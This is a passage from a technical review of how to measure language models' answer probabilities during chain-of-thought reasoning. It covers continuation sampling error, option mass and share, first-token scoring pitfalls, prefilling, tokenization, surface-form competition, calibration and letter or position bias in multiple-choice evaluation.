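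- Ballon and colleagues told the model in advance to answer with one letter, which left the suffix little influence over the form of the answer. On an open-ended maths problem, the suffix also affects whether the model writes a number, an expression or more working.
- Their suffixes ended the thinking before the answer, as did the one Zhou and colleagues used. The main suffix that Wang and Zhu published has no end-of-thinking marker, so a reasoning model might treat it as another line of working. In 30% of the failures they classified for Qwen3-32B, the model gave a recognisable intermediate result.
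- Wang and Zhu compared suffixes only at the 10% checkpoint. For Qwen3-32B, the gap between continuations and forced answers shrank from 54 points there to about 5 at the 70% checkpoint, and the effect of the wording probably shrank too.
- Showing that two curves have the same general pattern is an easier test than showing that their values match. Both could rise steadily with one always ten points below the other.

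None of the three studies varied these factors separately, so it is unclear which matters most. The choice of suffix seems relatively unlikely to distort the broad rise in accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but much more likely to distort early readings on open-ended problems. A sensible precaution is to use at least two suffixes, one of them only the end-of-thinking marker, and to report the difference at every checkpoint. An early answer switch that appears with only one suffix may reflect the suffix more than the reasoning.

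### Sampling the continuation distribution

If n_a of N continuations sampled from a prefix end with answer a, the estimate is:

Ĝ_k(a) = n_a / N

The continuations must be independent and keep the original chain's temperature, total token limit and rule for unfinished reasoning. Storing every final answer is worthwhile because recording only whether each one was correct would hide how the probability was divided among the wrong answers.

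Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute. Wang and Zhu drew eight at each of nine checkpoints, for a total of 72 per question. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, continuations from the 10% checkpoint averaged 2,276 tokens, about 5% more than remained in the original chain. If every continuation were as long as the rest of the original chain, the nine checkpoints would require 36 times as many tokens as the chain itself. At Qwen3-32B's average chain length of 2,878 tokens, that is more than 100,000 tokens per question.

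Having the model write out a forced answer at each of the same checkpoints would take at most 576 tokens in total, and having it give only a letter would take nine. The model would also have to reprocess each prefix, but that is much faster than generating new text.

### How accurate eight samples are

Eight continuations can produce only nine estimates, from 0 to 1 in steps of .125. If the true probability is .5, the standard error is √(.5 × .5 / 8), or about .18. At the 50% checkpoint of the running example, the true continuation probability of C was .70. C would appear four times or fewer in about 19% of sets of eight samples, hiding its clear lead. An answer with a true probability of .05 would not appear in about 66% of sets.

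Wang and Zhu describe the error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent samples can be far from its true value:

P(|Ĝ − G| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nε²)

One paper states that eight samples give an estimate within .25 of the true probability at least 91% of the time. However, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an error of ε or more by 2exp(−2Nε²), which is 2/e, or about .74, when N = 8 and ε = .25. Eight samples are therefore guaranteed to give an error below .25 only about 26% of the time. The inequality requires 25 samples to guarantee 91%.

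Hoeffding's inequality is deliberately cautious because it has to cover every possible distribution of values between 0 and 1. For a count of correct answers, the binomial distribution gives the exact figure. If the true probability is .5, an estimate is within .25 when between two and six of the eight answers are correct:

P(2 ≤ X ≤ 6) = 238/256 ≈ 93%

If the true probability is slightly below .5, six correct answers out of eight give an estimate of .75, which is just over .25 away. Only counts from two to five are then close enough, so the chance of an estimate within .25 falls to about 210/256, or 82%. This is roughly the worst case for any true probability. Eight samples are therefore much more accurate than the inequality guarantees, but 91% is not a safe minimum under either calculation.

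The error matters for stopping rules. Wang and Zhu use the 91% figure again to argue that if at least six of eight continuations are correct, the true probability is very likely to be at least .5. But a prefix with a true probability just below .5 would pass that test about 14% of the time at a single checkpoint. The number of passing prefixes with a low true probability depends on how common low-probability prefixes are, which can't be inferred from the inequality.

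Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Reducing it to .05 at a true probability of .5 takes 100 continuations. Averages over many questions are much more reliable because the errors at individual checkpoints tend to cancel out, so eight samples may be enough to describe a benchmark, though they give only a rough curve for any one question.

### Checking that the average stays flat

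Exact continuation probabilities have no predictable drift. If a study keeps every chain and continues each one under its original settings, the average success rate should therefore be the same at every fixed checkpoint and match the accuracy of the original chains, apart from chance variation.

Wang and Zhu found the expected pattern in a small test with closely spaced checkpoints. From 2% to 50% of the way through Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the success rate of its continuations stayed between 88% and 94%, while the accuracy of its forced answers rose from about 32% to 91%.

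In their main experiment, by contrast, the same model's success rate fell from 81% to 68% over the second half of the reasoning. With 500 problems, chance alone would normally change the rate by about two points.

Besides the placement of checkpoints by percentage, the token limit is a possible cause. Wang and Zhu say they limited continuations to twice the length of the remaining original text, which leaves about 576 tokens at the 90% checkpoint of a chain of average length. Continuations that went back to check their work could run out of tokens before answering, which would lower the success rate most at late checkpoints.

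Recording how many continuations run out reveals this problem. In the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, 7% of continuations from 30 control prefixes ran out, compared with 76% from the 12 difficult points.

Selecting problems by their outcomes can also create a trend. Wang and Zhu report some averages only for problems that the model solved in at least one of four original chains. For gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, that average rises from 81.7% at the 10% checkpoint to 87.1% at the halfway point. If the prefixes came from those same chains, this selection would favour prefixes of chains that reached a correct answer, and the average would rise even if every continuation probability were exact.

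A change of settings can have a similar effect. If the original chains used a temperature of 1 and the continuations used 0.6, early checkpoints would mostly reflect the model's accuracy at 0.6, while late ones would be closer to the accuracy of the original chains, because little reasoning would be left to change. A clear trend in the average is therefore a reason to check the selection of chains, the token limit and the settings before interpreting it as an effect of reasoning. A flat average doesn't prove that the procedure is sound, since errors can cancel.

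### What access each reading needs

To read a forced-answer distribution, a researcher must be able to insert text into the model's reasoning and see its next-token probabilities. Open-weight models allow both. Online services may return only the most probable tokens, and Wang and Zhu worked with the top 20. If an option is missing from the top 20, its exact probability is unknown, but it is at most .05, because the 20 listed tokens are each at least as probable and all the probabilities sum to 1.

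Sampling continuations doesn't require access to probabilities, but the service must show the model's reasoning and accept part of it as the start of a new response. Wang and Zhu suggest that their method could work with closed models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude, but they tested it only on Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. Ballon et al., Zhou et al., Datta et al. and Yu et al. also used only open-weight models. The largest model in any of these studies was gpt-oss-120b, so it is uncertain whether their findings about suffixes and accuracy apply to the leading closed models.

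## Probability that falls outside the answer options

When some of the probability falls on tokens outside the answer options, researchers can plot the options' raw probabilities or rescale them to sum to one. In the running example, B's curves under the two methods move in opposite directions.

### Option mass and option share

Option mass is the total next-token probability of the permitted answers. An option's share is its own probability divided by that mass. For a set of options O at checkpoint k:

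M_k = Σ_{o in O} p_k(o)

s_k(a) = p_k(a) / M_k

The running example gives these values:

| Share of reasoning written | Option mass | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Share of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .20 | .10 | .50 | .20 | .20 |
| 25% | .30 | .10 | .50 | .30 | .10 |
| 50% | .50 | .10 | .40 | .40 | .10 |
| 75% | .80 | .05 | .20 | .70 | .05 |
| 100% | .95 | .02 | .04 | .92 | .02 |

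Between 0% and 50%, B's raw probability doubles from .10 to .20, but its share falls from .50 to .40. An option's raw probability is the mass times its share. The mass grew to 2.5 times its earlier value while B's share shrank to .8 times its earlier value, and 2.5 × .8 = 2. The raw curve rises because the model became more likely to answer with any letter, while the share curve falls because C's share grew. Neither curve alone shows both changes, so a study should report the shares together with the mass.

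Rescaling doesn't change which option leads, so it cannot create or remove an answer switch, but it can move the settling point. With a threshold of .6, the model settles on C at 100% by raw probability but at 75% by share. With a threshold of .9, it never settles by raw probability but settles at 100% by share.

Shares are also less stable when the answer options have little total probability. Moving .02 of probability from tokens outside the options to C would raise C's share from .20 to .27 at the first checkpoint, but would barely change it at the last.

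### What the missing probability could change

An option's share is its probability given that the next token is one of the options. It describes how the model would answer if software blocked every other token. If the model could start its reply with "The" or "Looking at", it might favour a different answer.

Suppose that a reply starting with an option always gives that option as its answer, and that every other reply eventually gives one of the options. The probability that the written answer is a must then lie within this range:

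p(a) ≤ P(written answer = a) ≤ p(a) + (1 − M)

At 0%, the range is .10 to .90 for B and .04 to .84 for C, so the first row doesn't show which answer the model would write more often. At 75%, the range is .56 to .76 for C and .16 to .36 for B, so C leads however the missing probability is divided. The leading option is certain to stay ahead if its margin over the second is larger than the probability outside the options. If the margin is smaller, the leading option may still be the one the model would write most often.

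The choice between raw probability and share also affects how well calibrated a model seems, meaning how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) measured the average gap between the two for five small models on five datasets, with five versions of each prompt. It calculated the gap using both the raw probability of the chosen label and its share.

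The results from raw probability and from share differed by .149 on average and by more than .20 in 24% of the 125 combinations. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B on a sentiment test, where the gap was .891 by raw probability and .066 by share. The labels probably had very little raw probability, which made a mostly correct model look extremely unsure. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend shares for comparisons between studies. That seems reasonable for calibration, but a curve of shares would still need to be shown with the labels' total raw probability.

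### Where the missing probability goes

The most probable tokens usually show where the rest of the probability has gone. Four cases are common.

| Where the probability goes | Typical top tokens | Change that may restore the mass |
|---|---|---|
| An opening sentence or further reasoning | "The", "Let", "First", "Sure" | End the suffix with words that lead straight into the answer |
| Formatting | A box command, "Answer", a line break | Add the formatting to the suffix and read the token after it |
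| Another form of the label | "B" with a leading space when the study counted only "B" without one | Count both forms |
| An answer to another instruction | A letter when the suffix asked for a number | Delete the other instruction or supply the first words of the reply |

If the options are words instead of letters, some of their probability can go to synonyms too. Stopping the model partway through its reasoning causes a separate problem, because the most probable option at that point may not be the answer it would have reached.

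Ballon and colleagues found that the probability outside the answer letters fell as the Qwen3 models reasoned and was always low for the gpt-oss models. With the full chain of thought on GPQA Diamond, this probability averaged 2.9% for Qwen3-4B, 24.7% for Qwen3-8B and 1.0% for Qwen3-14B.

The cause was the `\boxed` formatting command, which Qwen3-8B produced in about 27% of its traces. The procedure still recorded an answer in these cases, usually A, because it took whichever letter had the highest probability, however small.

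| Qwen3-8B with the full chain | Traces with a box | Traces without a box |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer was A, GPQA Diamond | 82.2% | 16.5% |
| Recorded answer was A, MMLU-Pro | 68.3% | 11.4% |
| Recorded answer was correct, GPQA Diamond | 44.2% | 50.8% |
| Recorded answer was correct, MMLU-Pro | 33.6% | 71.6% |

The proportion of traces with a box is close to the average probability outside the answer letters, so in those traces nearly all the probability probably went to formatting. The recorded answer would then be the letter with the largest of several very small probabilities.

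Ballon and colleagues compared two groups of traces instead of removing the boxes, so harder questions could account for some of the difference in accuracy. But difficulty doesn't explain why accuracy fell over the last tenth of the reasoning, since the questions were the same at the 90% and 100% checkpoints. A curve of shares would have suggested that this last tenth led the model to choose A. Adding the opening of the box to the suffix and reading the letter inside it would directly test the formatting explanation.

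### A prompt that contained a second question

Probability can also leave the options because the model is answering a different question. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question about the same passage. The models had to forecast, from the options 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, how many of 100 readers who had the note but not the passage would answer correctly.

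The prompt quoted the full multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. The request for a forecast came afterwards. The researchers then read the probabilities of the five numbers at the first token of the reply.

On 120 such prompts, Qwen3-4B's most probable token was an answer letter 118 times and never a forecast number. The median option mass was about 1.4 × 10^-15. In one example, the letter A had a probability of almost exactly 1. When the model could write freely, it wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line, so its forecast came after the position where the researchers had measured the probabilities.

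Half of the notes stated the correct answer to the quoted question, so the model might have copied it. The other half were about an unrelated passage, and an answer letter was still the most probable token in 58 of those 60 cases.

To find the cause, Guo and colleagues tested seven models on 64 questions each, deleting the instruction from the quoted question and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the instruction but started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number would naturally come next.

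| Model | Median option mass, original prompt | Letter ranked first, original prompt | Letter ranked first, instruction deleted | Median option mass, opening supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 × 10^-15 | 98% | 0% | .999 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.1 × 10^-14 | 95% | 0% | >.999 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 × 10^-8 | 97% | 0% | >.999 |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.8 × 10^-4 | 98% | 50% | .93 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 × 10^-6 | 47% | 2% | .99 |
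| Falcon-7B | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 0% | at most 2% | .53 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | .39 | 72% | 2% | .89 |

Deleting the instruction almost eliminated the answer letters on five of the seven models. On Phi-3, they disappeared only when the researchers also deleted the list of choices. Deleting the list alone had much less effect on the Qwen3 models, where a letter still ranked first on 67–89% of questions. The instruction therefore seems to have been the main cause of the letters on those models.

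Falcon had a different problem. Its prompt ended without a space, so the most probable next token was a space or a line break. When the researchers added the space, a forecast number ranked first on 63 of 64 questions. Mistral's prompt had both this defect and the competing instruction.

Supplying the opening raised the median mass above .5 on all seven models and on two others tested with the same prompt. A milder fix, which put markers around the quoted question and asked the model not to answer it, worked less well. On Qwen3-4B, it left 43 of 64 readings with a mass below .5, compared with two when the researchers supplied the opening.

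The researchers then checked whether the forecasts had become more useful. On 240 passages, they compared each forecast with whether a model that had seen only the note answered correctly. They measured ranking accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of .5 is chance level.

Supplying the opening raised the average AUC of the three Qwen3 models from 0.4929 to 0.6152, a gain of 0.1223 (95% confidence interval 0.0449 to 0.1993). The original forecasts ranked cases no better than chance, even though the researchers had already rescaled them to shares. With the opening supplied, the forecasts ranked cases modestly well but were still poor as probabilities, with an average squared error of 0.2544, slightly worse than the 0.2500 from always forecasting 50%.

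A trajectory study could have the same problem if its suffix asks for something new, such as a confidence rating, while the original prompt still tells the model to reply with a single letter. The shares of the permitted ratings would still look like an ordinary distribution at every checkpoint.

### Small mass with a useful ranking

Guo and colleagues also found a case where the answer options had almost no probability, but their shares of it were still informative. They examined lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring language models' uncertainty. One of its methods shows a model a question and the model's proposed answer, asks whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the probability of the word "True".

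The models usually replied with a letter or a label such as "(A" instead of "True" or "False". On 500 questions each from MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the median probability mass of "True" and "False" was at most 1.2 × 10^-10 for MMLU and 5.1 × 10^-8 for TriviaQA. The table gives the average AUC of three Qwen3 models for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
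|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of "True" | .503 | .473 |
| Share of "True" against "False", same position | .660 | .860 |
| Share of label A against label B, opening supplied | .632 | .868 |

The raw probability was useless on average, but dividing it by the total probability on the answer labels made it a reasonable guide on MMLU and a good one on TriviaQA. Supplying the opening of the reply put nearly all the probability on the labels for most questions, but the ranking was about as good as before.

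The relationship between mass and share explains how the raw score could fail:

log p(True) = log M + log s(True)

On the MMLU questions, Qwen3-4B tended to have a smaller mass when its answer was correct. The mass alone therefore predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUC of .353, while the share alone had an AUC of .674. The raw probability, which combines the two, had an AUC of .423. On Llama-3-8B, the mass happened to be larger for correct answers, and the raw probability had a slightly higher AUC than the share (.659 against .618).

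The forecasts and the true-or-false scores both had a tiny mass, but rescaling gave a useful ranking only for the true-or-false scores. When the mass is low, the model is likely to write something other than an answer option, but the score can still be useful. A high mass also does not guarantee the best score. Deleting the quoted instruction raised the median mass above .9998 on the Qwen3 models, but the forecast ranking was less accurate than when the opening was supplied, by 0.049 on average across those models and Llama-3-8B.

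### First tokens and written answers

Researchers noticed the broader problem before they began measuring option probabilities at many points along a chain of thought. They usually scored multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of the answer letters at the first token of the reply. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) compared the results of this method with the answers that six models wrote. On opinion-survey questions, the two disagreed in up to 66.2% of cases, partly because some models refused to answer or opened with a word such as "Sure".

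Mismatches were also common on questions with a correct answer. On MMLU, Llama2-7b-Chat's first-token and written answers disagreed 51.4% of the time, and it scored 34.9% by first tokens but 41.0% by written answers. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch on the survey questions for five of the six models, but a worked example of the format could increase it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C about 85% of the time for Llama2-70b-Chat, although its written answers were much more varied.

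*Look at the Text*, a follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), includes a clear case of measuring at the wrong token. Gemma-7b usually began its reply by repeating "Answer:", so the answer letter came after the first token. Its MMLU score was 30.2% when scored by the first token and 50.8% when scored by the written answer. Reading the third token instead gave slightly more consistent answers, but still less consistent than the written ones.

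These were older models answering without a long chain of thought, and the mismatch was smaller for the larger Llama2 models. The problem still occurs when the scoring method doesn't suit the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering science questions, then scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, because many replies began with words such as "Looking" or "Let". When they added "Final answer:" after the same reasoning and restricted the next token to the answer letters, accuracy rose to 80.8%.

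Prefilling means adding text at the start of a reply or partway through it. The model then continues as if it had written that text itself. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested this fix on eight models and 14 benchmarks, starting each reply with a sentence that led into the answer letter.

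Prefilling raised average accuracy for every model, by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. The largest gain was for Gemma-2-9B, whose MMLU score rose from 33.9% to 72.1%. A few individual scores fell, including Gemma-7B's score on a test of moral decisions, which dropped from 77.5% to 64.3%. Instructing the models in the prompt was less reliable. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's ARC Easy score from 90.2% to 78.7%, while prefilling raised it to 94.7%.

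Cappelletti and colleagues also distinguish replies that start with an irrelevant token from those that start with an answer letter used in another sense. In "A possible answer could be C", the first token looks like a choice of A but is an article. Reading a few complete replies can reveal this error, but measuring option mass cannot, because the A counts towards the total.

The answer suffix in a forced-answer reading is itself a prefill, which is one reason the answer options often have a high total probability in such readings. Repairing the suffix therefore also changes the quantity being measured.

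### Counting every form of a label

Suppose that, after a suffix, a model gives a probability of .25 to "B" with a leading space, .25 to "B" without one, and .40 to "C" with a leading space. The remaining .10 goes to tokens that are not answers. C is the most likely answer if we count only tokens with a leading space, but B is if we also count tokens without one, because its total rises to .50.

| Tokens counted | B | C | Option mass | Leading answer |
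|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a leading space only | .25 | .40 | .65 | C |
| Without a leading space only | .25 | 0 | .25 | B |
| Both | .50 | .40 | .90 | B |

The two forms of B mean the same thing, and only one token can come next, so their probabilities can be added, giving .50. Counting only the tokens with a space would record C as the answer. Counting only those without a space would correctly put B first but give it a misleading share of 1.

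Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, used a sound version of this procedure to score ratings of interview transcripts. Lin added the probabilities of each label with and without a leading space, rescaled the totals, and kept the unscaled total as a measure of how well the model had followed the answer format.

Some models split a label with a leading space into two tokens, a space and a letter. Ballon and colleagues report that all the models they tested did this. Every label then starts with the same space token, so the first token cannot distinguish between them.

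Guo and colleagues found an example in a published prompt for rating summaries from 1 to 5. The prompt ended without a space, and on Qwen3-4B the five numbers had a median probability mass of about .00001. Adding a space before each number raised this to .994, but all five options then began with the same token, so every summary got the same score. In another test, counting a shared token once for each of five options gave a total probability of 4.985, above the maximum of 1.

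An option's tokens also depend on the text before it. When the researchers tokenized the options separately from the prompt, Mistral's mass appeared to be .45, but this was the probability of a marker for the start of a word. When they tokenized the options as a continuation of the prompt, the mass was about .000004.

### A checking procedure

Guo and colleagues recommend a series of checks for readings of this kind, which need only small changes for a trajectory study.

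1. At every checkpoint, save the raw probability of each option, the option mass and the most probable tokens of any kind. Plot the mass alongside the shares. If an online service returns only the top 20 tokens, the mass of the listed options is a minimum.
2. Look closely at any checkpoint with a mass below .5, the cut-off that Guo and colleagues used. It is a convention, not a sharp boundary. In the running example, it would flag the checkpoints at 0% and 25%, and the one at 50% would be exactly on the line.
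3. For a sample of these readings, let the model write another 20 tokens or so after the suffix. This should show whether it is formatting an answer, continuing to reason or answering another question. Include some readings with a high mass, in case an "A" is only an article.
4. Split each option into tokens as a continuation of the exact text before it. Check that the options start with different tokens and that the text has the right spacing. Add together all forms of the same label, counting each token once.
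5. Change one suspected cause at a time, for example by deleting an instruction or adding words to the suffix. Use the same wording at every checkpoint, since changing it only where the mass is low could create a false jump in the curve.
6. Compare the original and repaired readings with a known result. At the last checkpoint, the forced answer should usually match the one the model wrote after its full chain of thought. If the correct answers are available, check whether the repaired scores rank them better. If the mass rises but neither result improves, the repair may have changed only the format of the reply.

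## Competing wordings and built-in preferences for some answers

At the 25% checkpoint of the running example, B has 50% of the option mass and C has 30%. Some of B's lead could come from the letter itself, if the model tends to choose B regardless of which answer it labels. If the options were words instead of letters, an option could also trail because the model would normally phrase the same answer differently. Most corrections for these problems divide an option's probability by an estimate of how probable it would be without the question. These corrections are designed for single readings and are harder to apply along a chain of thought.

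### Several wordings for one answer

One CommonsenseQA question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The options include "Whirlpool bath", "Puddle" and "Cup". Only the first makes sense, but a model that sees the question without the options would more naturally write "Bathtub", which is not listed. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. Different wordings, or surface forms, of the same answer compete for a limited amount of probability, so the listed wording can receive less probability than a wrong option.

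Suppose the listed options are "whirlpool bath" and "puddle", and a model gives "bathtub" a probability of .50, "bath" .30, "puddle" .006 and "whirlpool bath" .004. Comparing the two options would select "puddle", even though the model has put more than .80 on wordings of the correct answer. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would fix this, as it does for the different forms of a letter, but nobody can list every way to phrase an answer.

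Small changes in an answer's wording can greatly change its probability. When Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 why a bar had closed, "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The first was therefore about 55 times as probable, although the two explanations are almost the same.

### Dividing by a neutral prompt

The correction that Holtzman and colleagues propose compares each wording with its own usual probability:

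score(a) = P(a | question) / P(a | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short text that calls for the same kind of answer but leaves out the question. For CommonsenseQA it was "? the answer is:", and for the bar example it was "because".

To see why this helps, suppose that a wording w always receives the same fraction f of the probability that the model gives to its meaning m. Then:

P(w | question) / P(w | neutral) = f × P(m | question) / (f × P(m | neutral)) = P(m | question) / P(m | neutral)

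The fraction f cancels, so a rare wording is no longer at a disadvantage. The following numbers are invented.

| Option | Probability after the question | Probability after the neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle | .006 | .003 | 2 |
| Whirlpool bath | .004 | .0005 | 8 |

"Puddle" is more probable than "whirlpool bath" given the question, but the question only doubles the probability of "puddle" while multiplying that of "whirlpool bath" by eight. "Whirlpool bath" therefore ranks first when each answer is scored by the ratio of its probability with the question to its probability without it. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information between question and answer.

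The cancellation is exact only if f stays the same. A question about spas would probably make "whirlpool bath" a more common way to say "bath", and the correction would give that wording too high a score.

### The evidence for the correction

Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, with 16 test sets. It had the best or tied-for-best accuracy on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. The table shows five of the results for the largest GPT-3 model.

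| Test | Plain probability | Average log-probability per token | Neutral-prompt correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The last two rows show that a wording's usual probability can help identify the correct answer. Many wrong endings in HellaSwag are strange sentences in any context, and dividing by the neutral probability removes the penalty for that strangeness. In ARC Easy, the correct answers are often stock phrases that are likely even without the question.

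The researchers reversed the COPA questions to test whether competition between wordings was the cause. In the original form, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the flipped form, each option starts the prompt, as in "It was 3 AM so", and the model scores the same ending, "the bar closed", both times, so different wordings can't compete.

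On the flipped questions, all three scoring methods had identical accuracy. This was guaranteed, because both options now have the same ending, with the same length and neutral probability, so dividing by either can't change which option wins. Holtzman and colleagues took the tie as a sign that competition had been the main reason for the other two methods' weaker results, but the methods would have tied whatever the reason.

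Comparing plain scoring on the original and flipped questions is more informative. Plain scoring was more accurate on the flipped questions for four of the eight models, equally accurate for one and less accurate for three. Its average accuracy rose from 71.9% on the original questions to 72.7% on the flipped ones, while the correction reached 74.8% on the original questions. The flipped sentences were less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit, but this control is only weak evidence that competition explains the gains.

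### When competition cannot change the winner

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, objected that researchers had judged such corrections only by accuracy, which can improve for other reasons. They defined the amount of competition as the total probability of all unlisted synonyms of the options. This can't be measured directly, but it can't exceed the probability outside the options, which is 1 − M if M is the option mass. Competition therefore cannot change the winner if:

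1 − M < p(top option) − p(second option)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of .55 and "puddle" has .35, which leaves .10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only .45. This is the margin test from the previous section applied to synonyms. In the running example, it gives these results:

| Share of reasoning written | Probability outside the options | Lead of the top option | Could competition change the winner? |
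|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | .80 | .06 | Yes |
| 25% | .70 | .06 | Yes |
| 50% | .50 | 0 | Yes |
| 75% | .20 | .40 | No |
| 100% | .05 | .84 | No |

B's early lead may be real even if it fails the test, since the outside probability may belong to tokens that are not answers. The test also cannot rule out a preference for the letter C, because such a preference moves probability between the listed options. When answers have several tokens, the bound also requires that no option is the beginning of another, as "2" is of "200", because the option probabilities could otherwise add up to more than one. At most 24 of the 1,140 MMLU questions that Wiegreffe and colleagues used had this problem.

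How often a reading passes depends heavily on the prompt. With eight worked examples, readings from the open model OPT 30B passed on 2% of the MMLU questions when the prompt gave the question without the options, 49% when it listed the options in a sentence, and 89% when it listed them with letters.

More probability mass on the answer options did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Across different prompts, the rank correlation between average option mass and accuracy was 1.00 on all three test sets for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, but ranged from −.42 to −.91 for OPT 30B. On MMLU without worked examples, showing the list of options without the question raised the mass from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the mass by only about three more points but accuracy by about 12 points. A rising option mass in a trajectory may therefore show only that the model is closer to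 answering in the expected format.

The neutral-prompt correction consistently improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but usually reduced the strongest models' accuracy when it did. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that the correction creates a new kind of competition, because an answer that fits many questions has a high probability under the neutral prompt and so receives a low score even where it is correct. They advise against the correction for instruction-tuned models that see lettered options, the usual arrangement in trajectory studies. It seems better suited to worded answers that the prompt does not list.

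Their models date from 2023 or earlier, but the correction is still used. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt.

### Calibrating with an empty question

A model can also favour an answer because of the prompt around it. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that GPT-3 tended to repeat labels that appeared often in the prompt's worked examples or near the end of the prompt. It also favoured common words. On a test with equal numbers of examples for each topic, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

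Their remedy, contextual calibration, starts by replacing the question with a meaningless input to see which answer the model favours. Given one positive and one negative film review as examples, GPT-3 should have rated the input "N/A" as equally likely to be either, but it gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The researchers then divided each label's probability by its probability for the meaningless input. A review with 60% for "Positive" would score 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the prediction would change to "Negative".

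This calculation is almost the same as the neutral-prompt correction, but it keeps the worked examples in the prompt, so the estimate includes their influence. Calibration improved accuracy in most of the tests, sometimes by a wide margin. On a news-topic test with no worked examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%.

The choice of meaningless input affects accuracy. On a sentiment test with one worked example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% when the input was "the" and 79.4% when it was "the man". Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs to reduce this dependence. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a case where the method adds a bias. When the task is to judge whether one text follows from another and both are "N/A", the model leans towards "yes", perhaps because the texts are identical.

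### Preferences for a letter or a position

In multiple-choice tests, the preference is often for a particular letter or place in the list. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and moved all the correct answers to each position in turn. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU in the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D.

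An answer option's letter and its position in the list normally go together, so the researchers separated them. They measured how much GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points with the usual letters, 5.1 with the letters shuffled among the options, and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that most of the bias came from the letters, although some models also strongly preferred certain positions.

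*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports the opposite for legal questions, where position mattered more than the letter. It tested three models on 400 questions but showed them only the options. If a model chose purely by position, its accuracies with the correct answer in each of the four places would add up to 100%, so a higher total shows that it recognises something in the correct option's wording. Reordering the options does not remove such clues.

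The standard remedy is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average the results. Covering every order of four options takes 24 readings, but rotating the list takes only four and still pairs each option with each letter once.

| Order of the options | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| X is A, Y is B | .86 | .14 |
| Y is A, X is B | .40 | .60 |

Averaging gives X a probability of (.86 + .60)/2 = .73, which is slightly closer to .5 than the .75 that the content alone would justify. Zheng and colleagues also found that averaging flattens the distribution.

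Their own method, PriDe, estimates the letter preference, or prior, and divides by it:

prior(letter) ∝ exp(average over orders of log P(letter | order))

In the example, this gives about .59 for A and .29 for B, which matches the original two-to-one ratio. Dividing the first row by the prior gives X its .75. The method assumes that the letter preference and the probabilities based on content don't depend on each other or on the order of the options. It needs little extra computation, because researchers can estimate the prior from as few as 5% of the questions and reuse it on the rest. Most of the predictions that changed were low-confidence ones.

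Taking a majority vote over different orders of the options can also help. *PageRecall* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from scientific papers and found that it chose D, the last option, on 22 of 50 questions. Voting over three orders raised accuracy on a separate set of questions from .854 to .902, but only two answers changed.

### How biased recent models are

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on eight newer models, moving the correct answer between positions. The table shows the percentage-point gap in MMLU accuracy between the best and worst positions for the correct answer. None of the models was in its thinking mode, and the prompts had no worked examples.

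| Model | Direct answer | After a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 |
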